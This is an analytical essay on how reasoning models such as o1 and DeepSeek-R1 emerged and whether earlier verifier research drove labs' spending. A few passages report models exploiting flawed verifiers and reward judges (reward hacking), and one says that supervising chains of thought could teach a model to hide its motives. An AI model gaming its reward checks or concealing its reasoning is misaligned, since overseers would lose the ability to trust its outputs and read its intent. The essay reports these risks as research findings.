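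Brown says something similar about Ilya Sutskever's earlier work on reinforcement learning. It did not produce a reasoning model, but the group built many things that later led to one. Brown's definition of reasoning also draws partly on ideas about verification. He told Sequoia Capital that reasoning problems have a "generator verifier gap", meaning that a correct solution, such as a completed sudoku, is much easier to recognize than to produce. But using this gap does not require a trained verifier. A person can check a sudoku with a pencil, and a lab can compare a model's answers with an answer key.

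Step-level checking seems to have lost out to other techniques. Lightman's phrase "bespoke systems" suggests this, and Pachocki says more explicitly that OpenAI trains the model to produce a good final output without directly supervising its chain of thought. One reason he gives is safety. If developers reward a model for thoughts that look polite or harmless, it may learn to hide its motives, and people who read its thoughts will learn less about what it is doing. He says that he and his colleagues realized this at about the time they saw the first reasoning models work.

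In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues argued for rewarding each approved reasoning step. Pachocki favors nearly the opposite. He wants no such reward, so that the reasoning shows what the model would do without it. OpenAI had therefore given up step-level rewards for safety as well as scale, and the "negative alignment tax" probably did not persuade it to spend more.

Models may still have done some of the checking. Kaiser says that a developer can ask a verifier whether the model's answer is "more or less the same" as the correct one, which is useful when the answer is a formula that can be written in several ways. This kind of verifier is given the correct answer, whereas the 2021 verifier had to judge a solution without it.

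These roles are compatible. A team can learn from a method how to sample and mark solutions, use its score as a baseline, and then replace it with a method that scores higher. The claim is harder to support because a lab that had skipped verifiers could have got most of the same help from GSM8K, MATH and an answer key.

### Other reasons, and the people who doubted

OpenAI also had reasons to invest in reasoning that were unrelated to verifiers or thinking time. One was that many of its researchers expected a shortage of training data. Kaiser explains that larger models didn't solve this problem because the amount of data a model needs grows roughly in proportion to its size. Reinforcement learning needed much less data. He said that GPT-4's successor GPT-4o, trained on most of the internet, solved about 13 percent of the problems on AIME, a high-school math competition, and that o1 solved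 83 percent after further training on a comparatively small set of math and coding problems.

Scaling reasoning also required a strong enough base model. Brown told Latent.Space that a model must reach a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps, and that the same methods would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2. According to Brockman's interview with Stratechery, GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022. The signs Brown found conclusive came 14 or 15 months later. If reasoning needed a model of GPT-4's quality, OpenAI could not have had its breakthrough in 2021, no matter how much its verifier had impressed the company. Brown thinks better base models are only part of the explanation, because the researchers also went through several rounds of ideas before the method worked.

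Some of OpenAI's leaders needed little persuading. The leadership kept investing despite early failures. When Brown joined, he read internal documents from 2021, 2022 and earlier in which Sutskever had a clear view of where the field was going. Nair's episode describes a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students, as feeling within reach in 2022. But Ilge Akkaya, who had come to OpenAI to work on robots, told Sequoia Capital that the reasoning approach was not obvious to her for a long time.

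People at OpenAI continued to disagree after the conclusive signs appeared. The company was smaller in 2023 and had fewer chips, so giving more to reasoning meant giving less to other work. Brown calls the decision to scale reasoning very controversial and says it made some people unhappy. Colleagues asked whether the company was concentrating too much on one idea, and whether a model that had improved at mathematics would improve at anything else. Even shortly before releasing o1, the team argued about whether the public would be disappointed that the model was not better at everything.

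One doubter left OpenAI for a competing lab after the discovery but before o1 was announced. This person later told Brown that the Strawberry models hadn't seemed that important and that OpenAI had seemed to be exaggerating. The doubter reconsidered after seeing how alarmed their new colleagues were when o1 came out. While at OpenAI, this person could have read both verifier papers and may also have seen some of the internal results, yet left unconvinced. That makes it harder to believe that the papers alone would have persuaded people who controlled budgets at other labs.

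The way OpenAI made decisions may have mattered as much as what it knew. Brown says that OpenAI worked like a startup, pooling its resources and making hard choices about where to put them, while other labs worked more like universities. One of his hosts recalled a former OpenAI manager explaining that Google had been slow to build very large language models because it had divided its compute among its researchers, and nobody could gather enough for a large bet. Two labs with the same evidence and beliefs could therefore have spent very different amounts on reasoning.

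### The same people on both projects

Several of the ten verifier researchers in the o1 credits had senior roles. Tworek, Kaiser and Chen, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, were among the project's leaders. The credits list Lightman, Sutskever, Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju as foundational contributors. Of the ten, only Cobbe and Kosaraju worked on both verifier papers.

This overlap shows that the people who ran o1 knew about the verifier results, but not that the results convinced them. Other lines of research have similar overlaps with o1. Sutskever, Pachocki and Szymon Sidor connect it to the GPT-f theorem prover in the same way. Jason Wei, the first author of Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting, had joined OpenAI by then and is another foundational contributor to o1. If shared authors were proof of influence, all of these projects would have to be credited.

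A better test would be whether the people who saw the verifier result first moved into reasoning research more often than similar colleagues who had worked on other things. Seven of the twelve people who wrote the 2021 paper appear in the o1 credits. But OpenAI was a small company that put a large team on o1, so judging whether seven is unusually many would require the same figure for its researchers in other areas, such as robotics or image generation. Some of the other five had left the company. John Schulman, for example, moved to Anthropic a month before o1 came out, so his absence from the credits isn't evidence of what he thought of reasoning compute.

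The overlap extends to a team called MathGen. TechCrunch describes it as the group in which Lightman worked on competition mathematics, and as an important source of the reasoning models. MathGen continued after the verifier work ended. Alexander Wei, who was not involved in the work on chain-of-thought prompting, told Scientific American in 2025 that he belonged to MathGen and that its progress had encouraged an attempt at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because the team kept working on mathematics as its methods changed, it probably valued the subject more than any one method. This fits Pachocki's account, in which mathematics guided the research and OpenAI used whatever raised the score.

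The internal documents that Brown read when he joined would be better evidence than any list of names, because their writers were not explaining the success of reasoning models in hindsight. If Sutskever argued in his plans from late 2021 or 2022 for more test-time compute because a small model with a verifier had matched one 30 times larger, the result influenced OpenAI when it could have made the most difference. If he based his argument on games, theorem proving or the shortage of data, the company was probably already working toward reasoning models without that result.

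## The test-time scaling studies of 2024

In the summer of 2024, while OpenAI was preparing o1 in secret, two groups of researchers published measurements of how much test-time compute could improve an ordinary language model. A group working mainly at Stanford published in July, and a group at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, published in August. OpenAI released o1-preview in September, but it had already decided to invest in reasoning by the end of 2023, before either paper appeared. The papers could still have persuaded its rivals to do the same.

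### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had models attempt the same problem up to 10,000 times. The title refers to the idea that a monkey typing at random forever would eventually produce any given text. The first author is Bradley Brown, not Noam Brown of OpenAI.

The group defined *coverage* as the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. Coverage rose with the number of attempts on all five of its benchmarks, which included word problems, formal proofs and programming tasks. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1 percent with 10,000. The coverage of a model with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27 to 57 percent on MATH. Many of that model's successes were probably lucky guesses, since the group checked only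 the final answers.

The most practical result came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs and feature requests. Each attempt was a whole session in which the model used tools to read and edit the code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the tasks with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43 percent. Extra attempts could also save money. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent and cost about 11 dollars in total, while one attempt per task with GPT-4o in the same software solved 24 percent and cost 39 dollars.

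Brown and colleagues fitted a formula to these curves. If *c* is coverage and *k* is the number of attempts, then

*c* ≈ exp(*a* · *k*^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. With one attempt, coverage is exp(*a*), and as *k* grows the exponent shrinks toward zero and coverage approaches 100 percent. The two SWE-bench scores, 15.9 and 56 percent, give *a* = −1.84 and *b* = −0.21. The formula then predicts 27 percent for five attempts, a little below the 29.6 percent that the group measured, and 65 percent for 1,000 attempts, which it did not try. The formula fits most of the group's tasks well but does worse on formal proofs.

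A predictable curve could matter a great deal to people who set budgets. Brown and colleagues note that similar laws for training gave developers confidence that large investments would pay off, and they present their own curve as early evidence of the same kind for test-time compute.

One weakness of the 56 percent score is that the group used the benchmark's own tests both to find a successful attempt and to grade it. A programmer fixing a new bug often has no test that detects it. About 11 percent of the tasks also had tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same code, but leaving those tasks out hardly changed the results.

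### Having a correct answer and finding it

Word problems have no tests to run, so another method has to pick the answer. The group tried majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The reward model acts as a verifier. The table converts the results for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct into approximate numbers of problems out of the 128 that the group took from MATH.

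| Attempts per problem | Problems with at least one correct attempt | Problems the best method answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 106 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 126 | 53 |

With a hundred times as much computation, the model produced correct answers to about 20 more problems, but the best method of choosing among its answers got only one more problem right.

Suppose a weak model solves the kennel problem in one of every hundred attempts. In 1,000 attempts it will produce about 10 correct solutions, and the chance that it produces none is less than one in 20,000. But majority voting will return the wrong answer, 56, if 300 of the attempts make that mistake. Now suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and 5 percent of the wrong ones. It will accept about 60 solutions, of which 50 are wrong, so a solution picked at random from those it accepts has only a 17 percent chance of being right.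 With 10,000 attempts, the verifier will accept ten times as many solutions, but the chance will still be 17 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the verifier would have to accept no more than about one in 900 wrong solutions.

The gap could be narrower than it was in this experiment. Brown and colleagues used a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters, and its results stopped improving at around 100 attempts, whereas results from the process reward model that Lightman and colleagues trained on PRM800K were still improving at 1,860. A better verifier would also have had sound reasoning to detect. Brown and colleagues read 105 Llama solutions with correct final answers to GSM8K problems, and the reasoning was sound in more than 90 percent.

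The gap also matters much less during reinforcement learning, because an answer key identifies every correct attempt, however rare. High coverage was therefore a better argument for training the generator than for answering users' questions by generating thousands of samples and selecting one with a verifier.

### Searching, revising and choosing by difficulty

Brown and colleagues gave every problem the same number of independent attempts. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model would do better if it used its attempts differently on easy and hard problems. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside for testing.

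The researchers first needed a verifier, but the PRM800K dataset proved "largely ineffective" for training one. PaLM 2 often produced bad solutions that a verifier trained on PRM800K scored highly, probably because GPT-4 had written the dataset's solutions. The researchers instead had the model finish each partial solution many times and estimated how promising each step was from the share of attempts that reached the correct answer. For example, if 12 of 16 attempts that start with 3 × 5 = 15 reach the correct 147 kilograms, that step gets a label of 0.75. The method needs an answer key but no human labelers.

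The first way of using the verifier was *beam search*, which drops bad solutions before the model has finished writing them. With a budget of 16 and a width of 4, it works like this:

1. The model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best 4.
3. The model writes 4 possible next steps for each of those, which makes 16 again.
4. The search repeats the last two steps until the solutions are complete, and the verifier helps choose the final answer.

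Beam search did much better than best-of-N with few samples but often did worse with many, because it found solutions that exploited the verifier's errors. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. A more elaborate search that looked several steps ahead before scoring generally did worst for the same amount of computation. This would have discouraged a lab that had hoped to copy AlphaGo's search.

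The second approach was to have the model revise its answer. PaLM 2 could not do this usefully when only prompted, so the group trained it on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. Its answers improved with each revision, even beyond four revisions. But it changed about 38 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones, so the group still used a verifier or a vote to choose among the versions. Revising in sequence worked slightly better than making the same number of independent attempts.

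The best method depended on how hard the problem was for the model. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, but on the next two it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method helped much. With revisions, easy problems benefited most from a single long sequence, which could fix small errors in a nearly correct answer. Harder problems needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts, since the model might have to find a different approach.

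The group could outperform best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation by choosing the best method for each level of difficulty. Revising with 64 samples beat best-of-N with 256, and searching with 16 nearly matched best-of-N with 64. These figures exclude the 2,048 samples per problem that the group used to estimate difficulty, far more than the number saved. The group acknowledged that a practical system would need to estimate difficulty with less computation.

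### Against a model 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues also compared PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. They gave both the same total amount of computation, counting training as well as use. A token of training again takes about three times as many operations as a token of an answer. If the larger model is *M* times the size, and *R* is the number of tokens a model writes in use for every token of its training data, the small model can therefore use

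*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

times as much computation per question as it needs for a single answer. As with the 2021 verifier, the saving in training goes furthest when people seldom use the model, which here means that *R* is small.

Snell's doctoral dissertation, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), gives the differences in accuracy as percentages of the larger model's score. The table shows three of the combinations, with the small model's allowance calculated for *M* = 14.

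| Questions | *R* | Attempts the small model can afford | Revising, compared with the larger model | Searching, compared with the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.16 | 258 | +21.6% | +19.1% |
| Medium | 0.79 | 63 | +3.5% | −35.6% |
| Hard | 22 | 16 | −37.2% | −52.9% |

With revisions, the small model did better than the larger one on easy questions even under the heaviest use, and on hard questions under the lightest use. Otherwise, the larger model usually did better on hard questions. Searching against a verifier, the method closest to the earlier OpenAI papers, did worse than revising in all three rows.

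Jones had found that training and search could be traded for each other much more smoothly in the board game Hex. In mathematics, extra attempts help little if the model lacks the knowledge or skill to get near a solution. That fits Noam Brown's view that a base model must reach a certain level before longer thinking helps.

The comparison also allowed the larger model no extra computation before answering. A company that can afford such a model can also run it for longer on each problem, so it seldom has to choose between a large model and a small one with a verifier. An executive reading the paper in August 2024 would have found good reasons to use test-time compute for difficult but manageable problems, and equally good reasons to keep building larger models.

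### When the checker makes mistakes

Programming seems to avoid the problem of choosing among candidate answers, because a computer can run tests on them. In November 2024, after OpenAI released o1-preview, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan published *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, which examines what happens when the tests miss some errors.

"Inference Scaling fLaws" tested models by having them write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Programs that passed HumanEval's tests were then run through a much larger set of tests. Weaker models had more programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. For some of these models, even the programs that passed the first tests were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o. Such a model can't match GPT-4o by making more attempts, because they produce more correct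 programs and more undetected failures in the same proportion.

In the kennel example, a solution that the verifier accepts from the weak model has a 17 percent chance of being right, because the verifier also accepts 5 percent of wrong solutions. With the same verifier and a model that is right half the time, the chance is 95 percent. The weak models in the Princeton experiment had a further disadvantage because their mistakes tended to occur on tasks with poor tests.

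Extra attempts can even do harm when undetected mistakes are penalized. Suppose a model has two tasks. It solves the easy one in 90 percent of attempts, and the tests catch all its failures. It never solves the hard one, but 2 percent of its wrong programs pass the tests. If a correct program earns 1 point and an undetected wrong one loses 1 point, the expected score is 0.88 with one attempt per task, 0.95 with two and 0.94 with three. With 200 attempts it falls to 0.02, because the model has almost certainly submitted a wrong program for the hard task. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero for a weak model when the penalty for mistakes was high.

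These limits don't apply to proof checkers, which never accept a false proof. Stroebl and colleagues also excluded the training behind o1 from their analysis. But they warned that models trained on an imperfect checker's feedback may learn to exploit its weaknesses, and that faulty checks can put wrong solutions into reasoning models' training data. Replacing a trained verifier with ordinary software tests therefore doesn't remove these risks.

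### Checking and trained reasoning after o1

After o1 came out, researchers could compare verifiers with models trained to reason at length. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) extends Snell and colleagues' approach by choosing the search method based on the model and the process reward model as well as the problem's difficulty. With this approach, a 7-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH and the high-school competition AIME, and used computation more efficiently. A 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH.

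Verifiers were evidently still useful for mathematics in 2025. But the result doesn't show that a lab could have used them instead of training models to reason. In January 2025, DeepSeek had released small models trained on R1's written solutions, so a small model of that time could already have learned from a reasoning model. Both tests also have short answers that are easy to compare.

DeepSeek gave up step-level verifiers early in its work on R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons: steps in general reasoning were hard to define, it was hard to judge whether a step was right, and the model would probably learn to exploit the verifier. R1's rewards came from fixed rules instead, and it still performed about as well as o1 on reasoning tasks.

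Some later researchers count those rules as verification. *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 result that methods with reliable verification use extra test-time compute more efficiently than methods without it, and counts R1 among the systems based on verification. In that broad sense, verification prevailed, but R1's checks relied on answer keys or test programs, which labs had before anyone trained a verifier.

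### Who could have acted on the papers

OpenAI had committed to reasoning more than six months before the first of the 2024 papers appeared, so the papers played no part in its decision. Snell and colleagues suggested that future work use the results of longer thinking to improve the model itself, but by then OpenAI was about to release a model trained in a similar way. In his dissertation, Snell calls the work on o1 and R1 "highly effective" and "subsequent" to his own, which is true of the publication dates, but he doesn't say that his study led to it.

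Google is the most likely place for the papers to have had an early effect. Three of Snell's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and he did the research there as an intern. Quoc Le and Azalia Mirhoseini, who co-authored *Large Language Monkeys*, also worked there. Snell and his colleagues thank Slav Petrov, a Google research leader, for "leadership support". Kelvin Xu, one of Snell's co-authors, says on his website that he led work on scaling laws for Gemini 1.5. People close to Gemini could therefore have known the results months before outsiders, although Xu says his own interest is pretraining.

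Jack Rae, who led the Gemini team's work on thinking, described how it began in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*. He said that Google assembled groups to work on thinking and test-time compute in "September, October time" of 2024, and that they had what they considered breakthroughs within about a month and released a first model in December. He credited Google's experience using reinforcement learning to improve Gemini's reasoning on problems with checkable answers. When the host asked why so many labs had built similar models at once, Rae replied that even very small bits of information about what is working attract people quickly. He didn't mention Snell's study in that answer.

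Google formed the groups within weeks of o1-preview, which suggests that o1 influenced the company more than the study did. The researchers must already have had many of their results by the spring or early summer, so if the study had persuaded Google's leaders, they could have formed the groups then. The study may still have played a smaller role. It came out only a month before o1-preview, and managers who knew about it may have been readier to act when they saw o1.

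Google had other reasons as well. The Decoder reported that the company had struggled to improve Gemini 2.0 much by adding training data. It also reported that the researcher Noam Shazeer, whom Google had brought back through a deal with his company Character.AI, was working on reasoning models. The deal dates from August 2024, so Google may have been interested in reasoning shortly before o1-preview. That would weaken the case that o1 was the only trigger, but it wouldn't show that Google was acting on Snell's results. In a conference talk, *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, Rae (2025) presents thinking as the latest answer to a long series of bottlenecks in language modeling, which he traces back to 1948.

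Noam Brown told Latent.Space that the colleague who left OpenAI unimpressed by the Strawberry models joined another lab, which "pivoted the whole research agenda" after OpenAI announced o1. Brown didn't name the lab. Its researchers could have read the verifier papers for years and the 2024 studies for several weeks, but they changed direction only when they saw a finished model.

A research director at such a lab who had followed the published work would have been 79 percent confident by mid-2023 that scaling reasoning compute would work. Suppose the two 2024 studies together were twice as likely if it works as if it doesn't. They would have raised her confidence to 88 percent. If o1-preview was then ten times as likely, the same ratio as for the experiment that persuaded OpenAI, her confidence would have reached 99 percent with the studies and 97 percent without them. The studies could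 have changed her decision only in the few weeks before OpenAI's announcement, or earlier if she worked at Google and saw the results in advance.

The studies may have influenced how labs used test-time compute more than their decision to pay for it. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Aletheia, an agent for mathematical research built on its Deep Think reasoning model. Aletheia checks each solution it generates, revises those that need minor fixes and starts again when it finds a critical flaw. Snell and colleagues had likewise found that revision suits nearly correct answers, while harder problems also need fresh attempts. Google's engineers may have taken the design from that study, but they could also have taken it from mathematicians, who have long worked in much the same way.

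## What moved the other labs, and the compute that followed, 2024 to 2026

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and published two charts about o1, the stronger model it was still preparing. The charts gave evidence from a working product that a language model's reasoning keeps improving as its developer uses more compute, which no verifier paper had done. Ten months later, at least one competitor was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the rest of its model's training.

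### Two charts and very little method

Both charts plot o1's accuracy on AIME, the high-school math competition, with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute the model uses to think in the other. The compute axes are logarithmic, and *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes the test-time trend as a constant gain each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. If every tenfold increase added 20 percentage points, for example, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 1,000 times as much compute. A rival could see that spending more would keep helping but would soon become expensive. OpenAI left the units off the compute axes, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had spent.

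Latent.Space's notes on its interview with Noam Brown quote Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, as saying that this curve might be the most important figure in language-model research since the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022. Chinchilla, a DeepMind study, set a precedent for a published curve changing how labs used their chips, because it led them to divide their training compute differently between larger models and more data.

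OpenAI said little about its method. It said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought, that the training needed little data, and that the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. The difference in limits would have interested any lab that was running short of text to train on. OpenAI also hid the model's raw chain of thought from users, partly, it said, for competitive advantage.

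The other labs were persuaded mainly by the scores of OpenAI's o1 models. OpenAI's 2023 verifier had reached 78.2 percent on MATH problems by choosing among 1,860 solutions to each. o1-preview scored 85.5 percent on MATH and o1 scored 94.8 percent, both with a single attempt per problem.

The same announcement contains the clearest public sign that OpenAI still used a trained verifier in the o1 project. On the 2024 AIME exams, GPT-4o solved an average of 1.8 out of 15 problems. The o1 model averaged 11.1 with one attempt per problem, 12.5 with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 13.9 when a "learned scoring function" ranked 1,000 attempts. This last method is best-of-N, which the 2021 paper also used, but with a far better generator. OpenAI did not describe how it had trained the scoring function, and the function's share of the last gain is unclear because the number of attempts also rose.

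OpenAI used a learned scoring function again at the International Olympiad in Informatics, where it entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many programs for each problem and chose 50 using the contest's public tests, the model's own tests, and the scoring function. It scored 213 points, while 50 programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. Selection therefore added 57 points over random choice, but missed another 149 that the model's programs could have earned.

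An executive reading these figures closely would have funded training first. The new training, and the longer thinking that came with it, raised the AIME score from 1.8 problems to 11.1. A thousand attempts per question and a verifier then added 2.8 more, but used about a thousand times as much computation. The comparison slightly understates the verifier's value, since the problems left for it were the hardest.

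### Outsiders looked for a verifier

OpenAI had shown that o1 worked without explaining its method, so outsiders turned to the company's earlier papers. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark of visual puzzles, inferred that OpenAI could generate large numbers of synthetic chains of thought and train on them. It left open how OpenAI selected them, though a process reward model was an obvious candidate. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, Interconnects compared o1 to AlphaGo, which combined learning with tree search, and expected OpenAI to take the model in many new directions.

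Many early attempts to reproduce o1 followed these clues. OpenR, an open-source project from October 2024, trained process reward models and used them to guide a search. Alibaba's Marco-o1 ran a Monte Carlo tree search that used the model's own confidence as the score. Microsoft's rStar-Math combined tree search with a model that scored steps, and improved both over four rounds of training. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 58.8 to 90 percent, so the guess led to a method that worked, at least for a small model on math.

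Others took the shortcut of training their models on o1's answers, which requires neither a verifier nor any understanding of how OpenAI built o1. One academic group that had started work on the day of o1's release was doing this by late November.

The verifier papers clearly influenced which techniques these projects used, but the people behind the projects had already decided to build something because of o1. If o1 didn't depend on step-level scoring during training, the papers may even have slowed some of these people down.

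### How DeepSeek did it without a trained verifier

In January 2025, DeepSeek matched o1 on mathematics with a simpler method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, and the released model, R1. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, an ordinary pretrained model, and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. A program compared the final answers to math problems with an answer key, and test cases checked the code. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization*, then compared each solution with the others written for the same question:

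advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Of the six solutions to the kennel problem, two reach the correct answer of 147 kilograms. If only the accuracy reward is counted, the group average is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.41 and each wrong one gets −0.71. The nonsensical solution that happens to reach 147 gets the same boost as the sound one, because the answer key is used to check only the final answer. DeepSeek relied on good reasoning reaching right answers more often than bad reasoning does.

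If the solutions to a question are all right or all wrong, the model has nothing to compare and learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that solves hard problems at least occasionally. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved a great deal. This supports Brown's view that reasoning needs a strong base model.

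Comparing solutions within a group also let DeepSeek replace a second neural network with the group's average reward. Developers usually train that network, which is often as large as the model itself, to predict from an unfinished solution how much reward it will eventually earn. GPT-f's value function served a similar purpose in 2020.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and generated about 5.3 million solutions, roughly seven times as many as OpenAI had labeled to train its 2021 verifier. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with one attempt, and to 86.7 percent with majority voting. Its answers grew longer, and late in training it began writing "wait" and reconsidering earlier steps, much like the backtracking that had convinced Lightman. R1 added training to make the reasoning readable and the model more useful in general. It scored 79.8 percent on AIME, and o1 scored 79.2.

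### DeepSeek's two failed attempts

Early in the project, DeepSeek had tried both of the methods that outsiders thought most likely. Guo and colleagues write that it dropped process reward models partly because steps are hard to define and the model might exploit the verifier. Labels from other models also might not be good enough, and labeling by people would not scale. A lab would also have to keep retraining the verifier as the generator learned to fool it, which uses compute and complicates the rest of the process.

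DeepSeek saw that kind of exploitation with a different learned judge, which rated how helpful an answer was. During training, the ratings kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The team used such judges for R1 only on general tasks, and only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning.

The second failed attempt copied AlphaGo. DeepSeek had the model break its answers into parts, used a value model to guide a search for answers, and trained both models on what the search found. A chess player has perhaps a few dozen legal moves, but a language model can continue a sentence in so many ways that DeepSeek had to limit the number of continuations from each position, and the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and because it guided every step, its errors spoiled both models' training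 data.

These results bear more on using verifiers to train a generator at scale than on verifiers in general. Guo and colleagues found that a process reward model was good at ranking finished answers and could help guide a search, and that tree search could improve answers at test time when the value model was already trained. They rejected both methods because the improvement was too small for the extra computation. They also warn that their failures do not rule out either method producing a good reasoning model, and rStar-Math lends some support to that warning.

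In their conclusion, Guo and colleagues list "a reliable verifier" among the needs of reasoning models, along with hard questions and enough compute. They mean a fixed rule, or a language model that compares an answer with the correct one, rather than a verifier like OpenAI's from 2021, so the phrase does not endorse the earlier research.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the chatbot Kimi, reached the same conclusion in the same week. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) cite o1 and Snell and colleagues' study of test-time compute, but use no tree search, value functions or process reward models. They reasoned that a long chain of thought can replace a search tree, because the model can try an idea, reject it and try another within a single answer.

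They also argued against scoring each step. Suppose the model starts the kennel problem by giving each breed only one dog's food, reaches 49 kilograms, notices the mistake, and corrects the answer to 147. Step-level scoring penalizes the mistake, while a reward for the final answer reinforces the whole attempt, including the recovery, which teaches the model to recover. The scoring rule in *Let's Verify Step by Step* would have the same drawback, because one bad step ruins a solution's score even if the model fixes the error later. Step-level scoring suited models that rarely corrected themselves, but it became less suitable once reinforcement learning had taught them to.

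Moonshot used a trained model to grade mathematics, but gave it the correct answers. In spot checks, a version that reasoned before deciding was right 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 84.4 percent for a version that gave only a score.

### What the followers said persuaded them

DeepSeek gave two slightly different accounts of its motives. In the introduction to its January 2025 paper, the team credits o1 with being first to scale test-time compute through longer chains of thought. The team calls effective test-time scaling an open question and lists earlier approaches, including the process reward models of Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues. That September, *Nature* published a revised version whose introduction doesn't mention o1. There, the team starts from step-by-step prompting and argues that human-written reasoning is expensive and limits what a model can discover.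 The verifier papers appear only later, as related work and in the account of what failed.

The January version is probably the better guide to the team's thinking because it is closer to the event, though researchers also cite a famous product to show why their own work matters. Neither version presents a verifier result as the reason for spending more on reasoning, but the earlier one shows that DeepSeek knew of these papers and regarded them as attempts at the problem o1 had solved.

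Before o1 came out, DeepSeek had already introduced its reinforcement learning algorithm in an early 2024 paper on mathematics, which also tested rewards for individual steps. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, that earlier reinforcement learning depended heavily on supervised data that took a long time to gather, so the team wanted to see what a model could learn without any. Peiyi Wang, who shares the credit for R1-Zero with Daya Guo, was also first author of the 2023 paper that introduced Math-Shepherd, a method for labeling solution steps without human labelers. Like Lightman, Wang worked on step-level verifiers before helping to show that a model could learn to reason without them.

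Guo and colleagues' own experiments probably influenced their budget most. Before training the largest model, they tried the method on one with about 30 billion parameters, using older chips, and they say the promising results let them scale up with confidence. Similarly, at OpenAI in 2023, a successful experiment convinced people who already had several reasons to try it.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the method depended on o1. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned from some of the many answers on the internet written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions media reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs. DeepSeek therefore repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. After this training,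 the model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's own finetuned version and 9.3 for GPT-4o. A lab with a public model, an answer key and enough chips could evidently have begun this kind of training before OpenAI released o1-preview. Few did, which suggests that the others lacked confidence that it would be worthwhile.

The other labs' explanations are shorter:

- **Moonshot:** Du and colleagues begin with the shortage of text. Pretraining can only use the data that exists, and reinforcement learning gives a lab another way to turn compute into better results.
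- **Google:** Jack Rae credits the company's earlier reinforcement learning on checkable problems.
- **Anthropic:** In a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek, chief executive Dario Amodei described reinforcement learning on chains of thought as a new focus of scaling in 2024. He wrote that several companies, including his own, had found it very effective for mathematics and programming, and singled out OpenAI's o1-preview.
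- **xAI:** When Elon Musk's company announced Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that trends seen while training the reasoning version of Grok 3 had made it clear that it could scale reinforcement learning much further.

None of these accounts gives a verifier paper as the reason for the spending. They are public statements by companies with something to promote, and Amodei was also arguing for export controls on chips, so he had a reason to present DeepSeek's success as an expected step on a known path. Still, the accounts emphasize different things, and each cites a shortage of data, another lab's model or the company's own results. At most, a published verifier result could have influenced the spending indirectly, by making those results seem worth looking for earlier on.

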